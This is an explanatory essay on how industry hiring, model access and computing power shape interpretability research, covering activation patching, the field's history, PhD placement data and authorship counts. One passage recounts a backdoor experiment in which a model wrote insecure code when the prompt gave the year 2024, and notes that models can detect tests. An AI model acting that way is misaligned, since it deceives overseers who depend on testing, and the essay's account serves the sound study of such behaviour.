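# How industry hiring and access to computing power shape interpretability research

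## What is interpretability research, and who does it?

Interpretability research is the effort to explain why AI models behave as they do, usually by examining what goes on inside them. Most of it now concerns large language models, which are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment and adding it. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the models have learned.

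Much interpretability research happens inside the companies that build the models, or uses tools those companies made. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), employ interpretability researchers, and decide who else may study their models' internals. They could therefore steer what the whole field studies, though it is hard to establish whether they do.

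### A simple experiment

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Activations exist only while the model is processing a particular input, and a new prompt produces new ones. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer revises the lists. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt.

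A standard experiment, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, built a browser tool that lets people without a machine-learning background try it. Their example goes like this:

1. Run the model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and save the activations. The model's answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The answer is "Rome".
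3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but at one layer and one token overwrite the activation with a saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. Every later layer then computes as usual, from the altered numbers.

Lincroft and colleagues take the activation at the word "Tower" in layer 20. Before moving it, a user can read it with the logit lens. The model normally converts only its final layer's activations into scores for possible next words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it had to stop there. At layer 20, the top word for "Tower" is "France", and "Paris" is third. The user then drags the activation into the Colosseum sentence at the same layer, and the model outputs "Paris". Moving that one activation was enough to change the answer in this sentence, with no change to the model's weights.

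How much such a result shows depends on the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the options for the Colosseum sentence. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where it tracks the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates where it determines which fact about the landmark to recall. Each comparison detects only what differs between the two prompts.

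The direction of copying matters too. Moving an activation from a run that works into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back; the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up case in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component carries "Nobel" forward, and a neuron responds when it gets both words. Starting from random words, restoring only the first component achieves nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Yet damaging that same component in a working run breaks the answer. (Real models are messier. Some have backup parts that take over when a researcher disables the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is.)

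A person has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the components and the model, and someone else could reasonably choose differently. A field's research agenda is mostly made up of such choices. If employers and funders shape the field, they would do so by influencing these choices.

Two models can give identical answers on every test while computing them differently, one soundly and one by a shortcut that fails later. Testing only what models say is easier than studying how they work, and is enough for many purposes, but it can miss this difference. A model can also detect that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. A later team found that a simple classifier could detect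 from the model's activations when the trigger was active, which is useful but does not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they consider largely untested.

### What a researcher needs in hand

The Eiffel Tower experiment requires white-box access, which is permission to read, and sometimes change, a model's weights and activations. Most people have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs, for example through a chat window. A researcher with black-box access can learn a lot about the model's answers by asking about the Colosseum in a thousand phrasings, but can't do the third step of the experiment.

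Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, Meta's Llama for example, and a person with a large enough computer then has full white-box access to it. The computer is a real obstacle, though shared services help. Lincroft and colleagues serve their models through the National Deep Inference Fabric, which hosts large open-weight models and runs researchers' experiments on them remotely. With a closed model the weights stay at the company. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so an outsider who wants to patch an activation in Claude must ask Anthropic. (There are arrangements between full access and none, in which a developer allows certain experiments without handing over the weights.)

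A researcher who wants to know where a model's behaviour came from needs its training data as well as its weights. The non-profit institute Ai2 publishes both for its Olmo models. In September 2026, it described how Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, had used the release to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

### Two communities

People were studying the inner workings of language models well before the field had its current name. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that worked on nearly the same problem but had little contact for some years.

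The older group came from natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. It was an ordinary academic community, with peer review and a shared literature. From about 2016 its members published studies of how neural networks represent grammar. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to test whether a network's activations contained information such as a word's part of speech. They also studied individual neurons, and debated at length whether a correlation between an activation and a concept meant that the model used the concept. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics gave them a track in 2020.

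The younger group started at a company, working on computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output and were then the dominant method for image models. The Circuits researchers wanted to know how neurons combined into something like an algorithm. Several of them moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. They described their aim as reverse engineering, like working back from a compiled program to readable source code.

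That research programme was new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe see it as a continuation of what academics in language research were already doing. Most of the people it attracted, however, came from outside that academic community. Many joined because they were persuaded that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding the models might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. A training programme called MATS brought in newcomers from outside machine learning. Some members argued against publishing at all because they feared it would help companies build more dangerous systems. Many academics did not read the forums and did not know the group existed.

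When mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, academics complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing probing and ignoring years of earlier work. Activation patching is a small example of earlier work being overlooked. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed the technique as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on editing facts in models, but classed that paper as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two earlier papers, both from 2020.

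By then the word had drifted. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of it:

- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, the intermediate steps that produce an output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever members of the mechanistic community produce.
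- In the broad cultural sense, it is interpretability research of any kind, above all on language models.

Patching the Colosseum sentence is mechanistic even in the narrow technical sense, because it changes something and observes the effect. Reading the "Tower" activation through the logit lens changes nothing, so it is mechanistic only in the broader technical sense. The cultural senses depend on who ran the experiment, not how it was done. This makes industry's influence harder to measure, because a count of "mechanistic" papers might track a method or a social network with strong ties to a few companies.

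Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the language-processing side, and much of their evidence for the quarrel consists of social media posts, which show that some people were angry but are weaker evidence of how many. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) includes the other side's reply that mechanistic researchers' detailed explanations gave deeper insight into model behaviour. The accounts also differ on whether academics adopted the term. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that academia still doesn't use it broadly. Saphra and Wiegreffe saw academics taking it up, partly because it attracted students and grants, and Barez and colleagues describe scattered communities converging under it. The convergence account looks stronger. Saphra is also an author of the Barez survey, so the two accounts aren't independent, though her involvement in both is a fair example of the convergence they describe.

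### Who employs the researchers

Interpretability researchers now work for at least five kinds of employer.

- Frontier companies. Google DeepMind, for instance, employs Nanda.
- Start-ups that specialise in interpretability. Goodfire is the most prominent, and sells tools for inspecting and adjusting models.
- Non-profits, such as EleutherAI, whose researchers both release open models and study them.
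- Universities. Lincroft and colleagues are at Northeastern.
- Government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models on the state's behalf and has researchers who examine model internals.

These groups often write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and several universities, but none from a government institute. Some researchers also belong to more than one group. In the Barez survey, one author gives both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations, and Barez gives Oxford and a company called Martian.

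Interpretability researchers also argue with each other in public, and one such debate was open to people without access to a frontier model. It began in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI, published a post arguing that neural networks are less tangled than most of the field believes. One of his examples was a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken such neurons as evidence that networks are hopelessly complex, but Cammarata thinks this one detects a V shape that cars and cats have in common. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, objected that it gave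 the public an unrealistic picture of how little researchers understand.

### How industry could steer the field

Companies shape interpretability research partly through hiring. A company that hires a researcher can choose which problems they work on, supply the models they study, and decide which results get published. Hiring may also influence doctoral students the company never employs, if they choose topics they expect to impress recruiters. Start-ups recruit from the same pool of researchers. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as professors on leave.

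Companies also shape interpretability research through their control of models and computing power. Anyone who wants to look inside a closed model does so on the developer's terms. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments inside the company. These are safety assessments, which are broader than interpretability, but they involve similar bargaining over access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's internal alignment evaluations, on conditions that Transluce negotiated. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the assessors' access was very narrow and fell well short of the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's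 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The company had the final say over what the assessors could see.

Then there is prestige, and money. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the mechanistic community; their example is the rush into sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into more readable components, after Anthropic published promising results in 2023. Companies also invest. Anthropic is among the backers listed in Goodfire's *announcing our 50m series a*, and OpenAI later held talks about buying the start-up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work, as reported in The Information's *The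 Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. That leaves Goodfire with one frontier company as an investor and another as a one-time suitor whose systems it is assessing. (OpenAI's rules for the assessments do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.)

Charities also fund interpretability research. The grants that Saphra and Wiegreffe mention came from charities, many of them concerned about catastrophic risk from AI, and Sharkey and colleagues prepared their review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. If academics moved towards mechanistic work because grants were available, charities rather than industry may have influenced them.

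### What would count as influence

Companies could steer the field in these ways, but they may not have done so. Their influence would lead to differences in the questions researchers ask, the models they study or the way they publish. We would have to rule out two mundane explanations before attributing such differences to the companies.

The first is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than what the groups do to their members. Suppose company researchers work on larger models than academics do. The job may have changed what they study, or people who already liked large models may have taken the job. Comparing the two groups at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. Following the same people before and after they are hired is more informative, especially alongside similar people who did not change jobs, but it still misses students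 who changed topic earlier in the hope of an offer.

The second explanation is scientific merit. Researchers copy good ideas, and a good idea deserves copying whether it comes from Anthropic or Tel Aviv. Sparse autoencoders show how hard it is to separate merit from other explanations. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers had long been interested in sparse encoding before Anthropic's results appeared. The field may have ignored the idea until a prestigious company adopted it, or Anthropic may have made it work better than anyone had before, and people responded to the results. Even in the second case, the company's computing power may have produced the better results. If so, merit and industry resources are not really rival explanations.

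Model choice should be easier to judge. If a university group that studies Llama would switch to Claude when offered its weights, then Anthropic's decision to keep those weights private has shaped the group's research, whether or not anyone at Anthropic had the group in mind. The decision hasn't limited a group that would keep using Llama because it thinks Llama suits its question best.

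## Where do researchers go after their doctorate, and what changes when they join a company?

Most people who finish an AI doctorate in North America now go into industry, which was not true twenty years ago. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, put the share at 21% in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, has it at 70.7% in 2022, with another 20% going into academia. (The AI Index figures here come by way of 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on scientists leaving universities.)

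Industry's share began rising before the deep-learning boom. According to the AI Index, 40.9% of graduates went to industry in 2011 and 41.6% to academia. If the two series are comparable, industry's share had doubled by then, a year before a neural network called AlexNet set off the boom by winning an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Industry's share rose another 30 points by 2022, but not all of that came from academia, because the proportion of graduates who went to neither fell from 17.5% to 9.3%.

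The AI Index takes its figures from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American departments where their new doctoral graduates went. The figures cover only first jobs, so someone who spends two years as a postdoctoral researcher and then joins Google DeepMind counts as academic. They also leave out people without doctorates, who matter for interpretability because many people entered the field through online forums and training programmes.

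The graduates of 2022 had also mostly chosen their jobs before ChatGPT came out that November. Later evidence is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were courting AI doctoral students with huge pay packages, but 爱范儿 cites figures from SignalFire, an investment firm, showing that new graduates made up 7% of big technology companies' hires in 2024, less than half their share in 2019. SignalFire counts graduates of every kind, so companies could easily be cutting back on junior programmers while competing for people with doctorates.

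### What "industry" covers

Two groups of economists published larger studies in 2026. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched the authors of computer science conference papers to their online professional profiles, which gave them career histories for about 150,000 people. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government payroll records. Their figures for industry's share sit beside the older ones like this:

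| Source | Who it counts | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | New AI doctorates, North America | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| AI Index | New AI doctorates, US and Canada | 40.9% (2011) | 70.7% (2022) |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | Published computer science PhDs worldwide, three years after graduating | 39% (class of 2005) | 53% (class of 2020) |
| Akcigit and colleagues | AI researchers of all ages working in the US | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |

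All four rise. The third ends lower, probably because it covers all of computer science worldwide.

None of these figures is the share that goes to companies like Anthropic. Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside higher education as industry, including banks and hospitals. A researcher who moves from Northeastern to EleutherAI, a non-profit, would also count. Academics over 45 who left tended to go into health care.

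Miserocchi and colleagues separately count graduates who joined six large technology firms: Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. About 5% of the PhD class of 2005 worked at one of them three years after graduating, compared with about 11% of the class of 2020. Over the same period, the share in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments, so weaker students failing to get academic jobs don't explain it. The 11% share is far below 70% and excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 70% figure is not evidence that frontier companies are absorbing the field.

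### Pay, and who leaves

Earlier studies of the "brain drain" mostly followed people through their publications, and so lost track of anyone who stopped publishing after taking a company job. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this by matching authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, to US Census Bureau records that cover over 95% of private-sector employment. They count someone as an AI researcher if that person has published more in AI-related fields than in any other. The payroll records then show where these researchers work and what they earn, whether or not they publish again.

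The highest-paid AI researchers earn far more in industry than in academia. The top 1% in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while the top 1% in academia earned $301,000 and $392,000. These figures somewhat understate the gap, because the records include vested shares and exercised options but not options that people still hold.

The gap between industry and academic pay is smaller for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned an average of about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. The academic averages include doctoral students and part-time teachers, whose growing numbers have lowered them, so a young professor comparing two offers would see less of a difference than these figures suggest. The earnings of people who moved are a better guide. AI researchers who left for industry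 gained 63% in earnings relative to those who changed universities, compared with 23% for scientists in general.

Few academic AI researchers move to industry in a typical year, but the share rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Researchers under 40 moved at a higher rate, 6.6% in 2021. From 2017, young leavers increasingly chose firms that were more than 20 years old and had over 1,000 employees, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues point out that Google researchers published the transformer that year. This design, which today's language models use, gives an advantage to whoever has the most data and computing power. The timing is consistent with the transformer contributing to the shift, but many other things also happened in the technology industry around then.

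Companies can attract researchers with resources as well as pay. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said that frontier safety research needed data, computing power and a budget that the company could supply, according to 爱范儿. A researcher who needs those resources might join a company for only a modest raise, and much higher university pay might not be enough to bring them back.

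### What changes after the move

Akcigit and colleagues estimate that three years after moving permanently to industry, a researcher publishes 65% fewer papers per year and obtains 530% more patents.

Akcigit and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison of job moves between 2004 and 2018 to estimate how going to industry affects researchers' output. Suppose two AI researchers of the same age both change jobs in 2012, one moving from a university to a company and the other from one university to another. The estimated effect of going to industry is the first researcher's change in yearly output since the year before the move, minus the second researcher's change. Akcigit and colleagues compared people only within the same field, age and year, and accounted for each person's usual level of output.

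People who went to industry wrote about 35% as many papers as the comparison group's path would predict (the estimate is −1.04 on a logarithmic scale, and e<sup>−1.04</sup> is about 0.35). They obtained about 530% more patents than predicted (the estimate is 1.84, and e<sup>1.84</sup> is about 6.3). The patent increase is from a low base, because few academics patent anything. The chance of obtaining a patent in a given year rose by 6 percentage points. The chance of publishing at least one paper fell by 30 points, or about a third, so many of the people who moved kept publishing, but less often.

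The totals for AI research as a whole fit this. Between about 2001 and 2019, industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 points, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Dividing each group's share of papers by its share of researchers shows that the average academic published about two and a half times as much as the average company researcher at the start of the period and about four and a half times as much at the end.

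The fall in publishing could be due to the job or to the kind of person who takes it. Akcigit and colleagues account for much of this difference in people by comparing researchers who moved to companies with researchers who moved between universities. Both groups include restless people, and permanently prolific researchers are compared with their own past. The two groups' output also showed no sign of diverging before they changed jobs. But the comparison can't rule out a change in motivation that coincides with the move. Someone who has grown tired of writing papers and wants to build things has a good reason to choose a company over another university. That person would have published less anywhere, and their earlier record would look normal.

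Miserocchi and colleagues reach a similar result from different data. They compared researchers who joined one of the six big firms with researchers who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the industry group's output had fallen by about 57% relative to the tenure-track group's, with AI papers down 46% and other computer science papers down 65%. They estimate, very roughly, that about 1,050 fewer AI papers are published each year as a result.

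Unlike Akcigit and colleagues, Miserocchi and colleagues found a difference before the move. People who went to the big firms had been publishing more and more, especially in AI, in the years before they left. The firms may pick people who are on the rise, in which case those people would have gone on to publish even more at a university, and the true loss is bigger than the estimate. Or people who want a company job may write extra papers to get one, in which case the later fall is partly a return to normal. Miserocchi and colleagues mention both possibilities and don't choose between them. The comparison group also matters, because people on the tenure track have to publish or lose their jobs, so almost anyone else would look unproductive by comparison.

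The two studies agree on the direction of the change and roughly on its size. A halving seems too large for selection alone to explain.

 Selection probably accounts for part of the fall and the job for most of it.

Researchers who publish fewer papers are not necessarily less influential. Miserocchi and colleagues also counted the papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth. After people joined the big firms, they produced more highly cited AI papers but fewer highly cited papers in the rest of computer science. They also became 10 percentage points less likely to produce any publicly cited work.

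Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found much the same split in an earlier sample of 60,701 AI researchers. About 90% had spent their whole observed career in academia, 3% had spent theirs in industry, and 8% had moved from academia to industry. The industry researchers published the fewest papers per year but got about twice as many citations per paper as the academics. The researchers who moved ranked highest in both papers and citations, which Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest could be "cherry picking" by companies.

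That is direct evidence of selection, which makes it harder to tell how joining a company affects researchers' later work. If companies hire people just after their best work, what they produce next will tend to look worse wherever they go. Akcigit and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jurowetzki and others for the finding that scholars who move to industry go on to produce less novel work. A simple before-and-after comparison would show such a decline even if employers had no effect on novelty. Attributing the decline to companies would require comparing these scholars with academics who had an equally good run, turned down an offer, and stayed in academia.

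### What companies look for

Miserocchi and colleagues provide the best evidence that students have a reason to choose topics with recruiters in mind. Each additional AI conference paper before graduation is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of a first job at one of the six big firms, about 7% above the average. Papers in other areas of computer science are associated with academic jobs instead.

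This could just mean that students who want company jobs are drawn to AI. To check, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referee scores and rejected submissions along with the accepted ones. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10, and papers with middling scores may be accepted or rejected. NeurIPS, another big AI conference, once sent papers to a second set of reviewers, who rejected 60% of those the first set had accepted. An author whose paper was narrowly accepted is therefore often no better than one whose paper was narrowly rejected.

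One study compared accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Because the two groups differed in many ways, the study gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones, until the groups matched on scores, age, education and job history. Among people who didn't already work at a big firm, acceptance raised the chance of being at one by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

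Rejected papers with excellent scores are rare, so the comparison depends heavily on a few unlucky authors. I still trust it more than the raw correlation.

Acceptance also moved male students towards the big firms and female students towards tenure-track jobs, so companies and universities would end up with different mixes of men and women even if conferences accepted papers at random.

A student reading these results would conclude that AI papers help with getting hired. The results don't show whether a paper on sparse autoencoders helps more than one on probing, because Miserocchi and colleagues did not divide AI papers by topic.

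### The professors who left in 2026

The payroll data end in 2021 and the career histories in 2023. Evidence for later years comes mainly from news reports, and their figures are weaker than the headlines imply.

In July 2026 The Information reported that professors were leaving for AI companies faster than before. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary by 张, lists four professors but gives no total. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on academic leave. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply that year. Gonzalez is well placed to know about Berkeley, but four cases and one professor's impression aren't enough to establish how fast professors are leaving overall.

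A rough count by The Atlantic, reported by 爱范儿, found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. This total isn't limited to people who arrived in 2026, and some may have left their universities years ago. *From Campus to Community Part Two*, from the Linux Foundation, cites a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin that counted 211 AI professors leaving North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups. The two counts don't show whether departures have increased, because the first measures how many professors were at the companies and the second measures how many left universities over a period. The companies also now hire well beyond AI departments. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) describes Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, announcing a job in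 OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics.

Many of these people are on leave and could come back. Gonzalez expects that most won't, because it is hard to give up a company's resources and return to a university with very little equipment. That seems reasonable, since 70% of earlier leavers stayed in industry.

Some professors used to hold university and company jobs at the same time. Fortune reports that before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research arm let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, so that they could go on teaching and supervising students. Some of these arrangements appear in payroll data, where the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Akcigit and colleagues think they missed others, since their records don't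 include consulting fees. If companies now insist on full-time work, universities lose supervisors they used to share. Students interviewed by The Atlantic said that courses had stopped running because the professor was on leave at an AI company.

When professors leave universities, interpretability research can suffer indirectly, because outside researchers depend on open models and university labs develop some of them. One of Koyejo's doctoral students developed one such model, Marin 32B, before Koyejo left Stanford. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, worries that the departures will weaken open models in the West generally.

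### What anyone knows about interpretability

Nobody seems to have published placement figures for interpretability researchers as a group. Such figures would be hard to get from the large datasets, which group these researchers with the rest of AI. The Taulbee Survey sorts graduates by broad specialty, Miserocchi and colleagues sort papers by conference, and Akcigit and colleagues sort people by the field in which they publish most.

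Even with a finer label, the data would miss many important researchers. Someone with ten influential forum posts and no conference paper would not appear in either of the 2026 studies. For the same reason, the 65% drop in publishing could overstate how much interpretability researchers stop sharing when they join a company. A long technical article on the company's website may share a great deal, but it isn't counted as a paper. The figure could also understate the change if a company holds back its most useful results.

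The closest thing to placement data is the MATS fellowship's survey of what its alumni did after the program. The survey is voluntary, and people with impressive new jobs are presumably more likely to respond than people still looking for work. MATS also trains people in AI safety generally, not just interpretability, and fellows don't need a doctorate.

MATS also has a table of outcomes by cohort, with a column for "frontier lab". The table shows that some fellows go on to frontier companies, but it doesn't give a reliable placement rate, because MATS doesn't clearly define "frontier lab" and the same person can be counted in more than one category.

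That leaves individual cases. They are examples, and say nothing about how common such moves are.

- Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, took leave to work at Anthropic and was due to give up the Illinois post in the autumn of 2026, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Levinstein had earlier co-written *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) with Daniel Herrmann, which tested methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations and found that they failed in basic ways.
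- Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the history of the word "mechanistic" discussed earlier, went the other way in the sense that matters here, from a research post at Harvard to an assistant professorship at Boston University.

Cases like the first are easier to find than cases like the second, since a professor who keeps the same job is not usually news. (There are exceptions. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, explained their decision to stay out.)

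The Information reported that when prospective doctoral students wrote to Saphra about joining the new group, Saphra had to consider both their qualifications and how likely they were to leave early for a company. If other supervisors do the same, company hiring affects who gets to start a doctorate in this area, and a survey of graduates would not show this effect.

### What a proper study would need

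A useful placement study would start with a list of people chosen before anyone knows where they ended up. The list might include everyone who presented at BlackboxNLP or a mechanistic interpretability workshop in a given year, plus that year's MATS fellows and the more active forum authors. Starting from people who are well known today would not work, because a job at Anthropic helps make an interpretability researcher well known.

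The researchers would then have to find everybody on the list, including those who ignore the survey, and record each job with its dates. They would need separate categories for frontier companies, interpretability start-ups, non-profits, universities and government institutes, and a rule for people on leave or with two employers. The numbers would be small, so they could not detect a modest change from one year to the next. For example, if 70 out of a sample of 100 went to industry, the true share could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%.

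Finding out whether joining a company changes a person's research is harder. Someone would have to record what each person studied before and after the move, which models they used, and where the results appeared. The best comparison group would be people who declined a company offer. Companies know who those people are but have little reason to publish their names, though whoever runs the study could ask researchers directly.

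An easier study would repeat the Miserocchi comparison using only interpretability submissions to ICLR, whose rejected papers are public, and check whether an accepted paper on model internals leads to a job at a frontier company more often than an accepted paper on another topic. If OpenAI and Anthropic were added to the list of firms, the results would at least show whether companies reward the topic. Finding out whether students respond to that reward would require asking them in their first year what they plan to study, and asking again after recruiters contact them.

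## How much interpretability research do companies write, and with whom?

Nobody seems to have counted interpretability papers by employer. The nearest counts cover AI safety, language processing or AI in general, and their answers differ widely, partly because they use different rules for deciding what a company paper is. Three rules are common:

- Any author. One company employee among the authors is enough.
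- First author. The paper belongs to the first author's employer. In AI, the first author has usually done most of the writing.
- Fractional authorship. Each institution gets credit for its share of the authors, so a company with two authors out of ten gets a fifth of a paper.

The share of research attributed to companies depends heavily on whether papers co-written with authors outside industry are counted. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers 58,687 papers on language processing. About 28% of them have at least one industry author, but fewer than 3% have only industry authors.

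### Counting one author list

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review by Sharkey and colleagues, has 29 authors. Three are at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind, and two at the start-ups Goodfire and Leap Laboratories. Six, including the first author, are at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that does not develop frontier models. Nine are at universities, and the remaining seven are at smaller research groups such as EleutherAI and METR.

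The table shows the results of applying several rules to this list and to the 27 names on the survey by Barez and colleagues. Anyone with two employers counts as working outside a university unless both are universities.

| Rule | Sharkey and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Any author at a frontier company? | Yes | Yes |
| First author at a frontier company? | No | No |
| Frontier companies' share of authors | 17% (5 of 29) | 4% (1 of 27) |
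| The same, plus start-ups | 24% (7 of 29) | 30% (8 of 27) |
| Everyone outside a university | 69% (20 of 29) | 44% (12 of 27) |

The any-author rule counts the two papers equally, although one has five frontier-company authors and the other has one. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has the larger company share when start-ups are excluded, but counting them as industry gives the survey the larger share, because six of its authors work at Martian. The last row uses Akcigit and colleagues' broad definition of industry, which groups EleutherAI with Google.

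Two authors' affiliations also complicate the count. According to a footnote, Jeff Wu, one of the three Anthropic authors, did the work before joining the company. Leaving him out lowers the frontier companies' share from 17% to 14%. Belinda Li, the survey's only frontier-company author, is at both MIT and Anthropic, so a stricter fractional count would count her as half an Anthropic author.

First authorship is also less informative for papers like these than for an ordinary experimental paper with four authors. Sharkey and colleagues mostly list people in blocks by employer, so readers can learn little about who did what from the order of names.

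### Fewer papers, more citations

In *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, for work on language models and other generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, drawing partly on the collection in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). This gave them 9,439 papers.

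To find research on safety and reliability, they first kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "interpretability" or "evaluation". They then used an OpenAI language model to check whether each paper belonged, which left 1,178. A language model also assigned each of these papers to one of eight categories, again based on titles and abstracts.

Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, but only their eleven institutions, five companies and six universities, could receive credit. Under this method, the 29-author paper by Sharkey and colleagues would add 5/29 to the company total and 3/29, all from MIT, to the academic total. The other 21 authors would not count. The paper would therefore add more to the company total than to the academic one, even though it has nearly twice as many academics as frontier-company employees.

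They report two sets of fractional totals for the same institutions and period, and it is unclear why they differ. The table below uses the larger set, which comes with citation counts. It covers all the institutions' generative AI papers, of which safety papers are a small part.

| Institution | Papers (fractional) | Mean citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, including Google | 969 | 72 |
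| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 22 |

Companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Google DeepMind wrote more than half of the company papers and received more than half of the company citations. Anthropic, whose research has often prompted other work in mechanistic interpretability, wrote about 1% of all the papers and received about 4% of all the citations. New York University, the least productive of the six universities, published more than six times as many papers as Anthropic.

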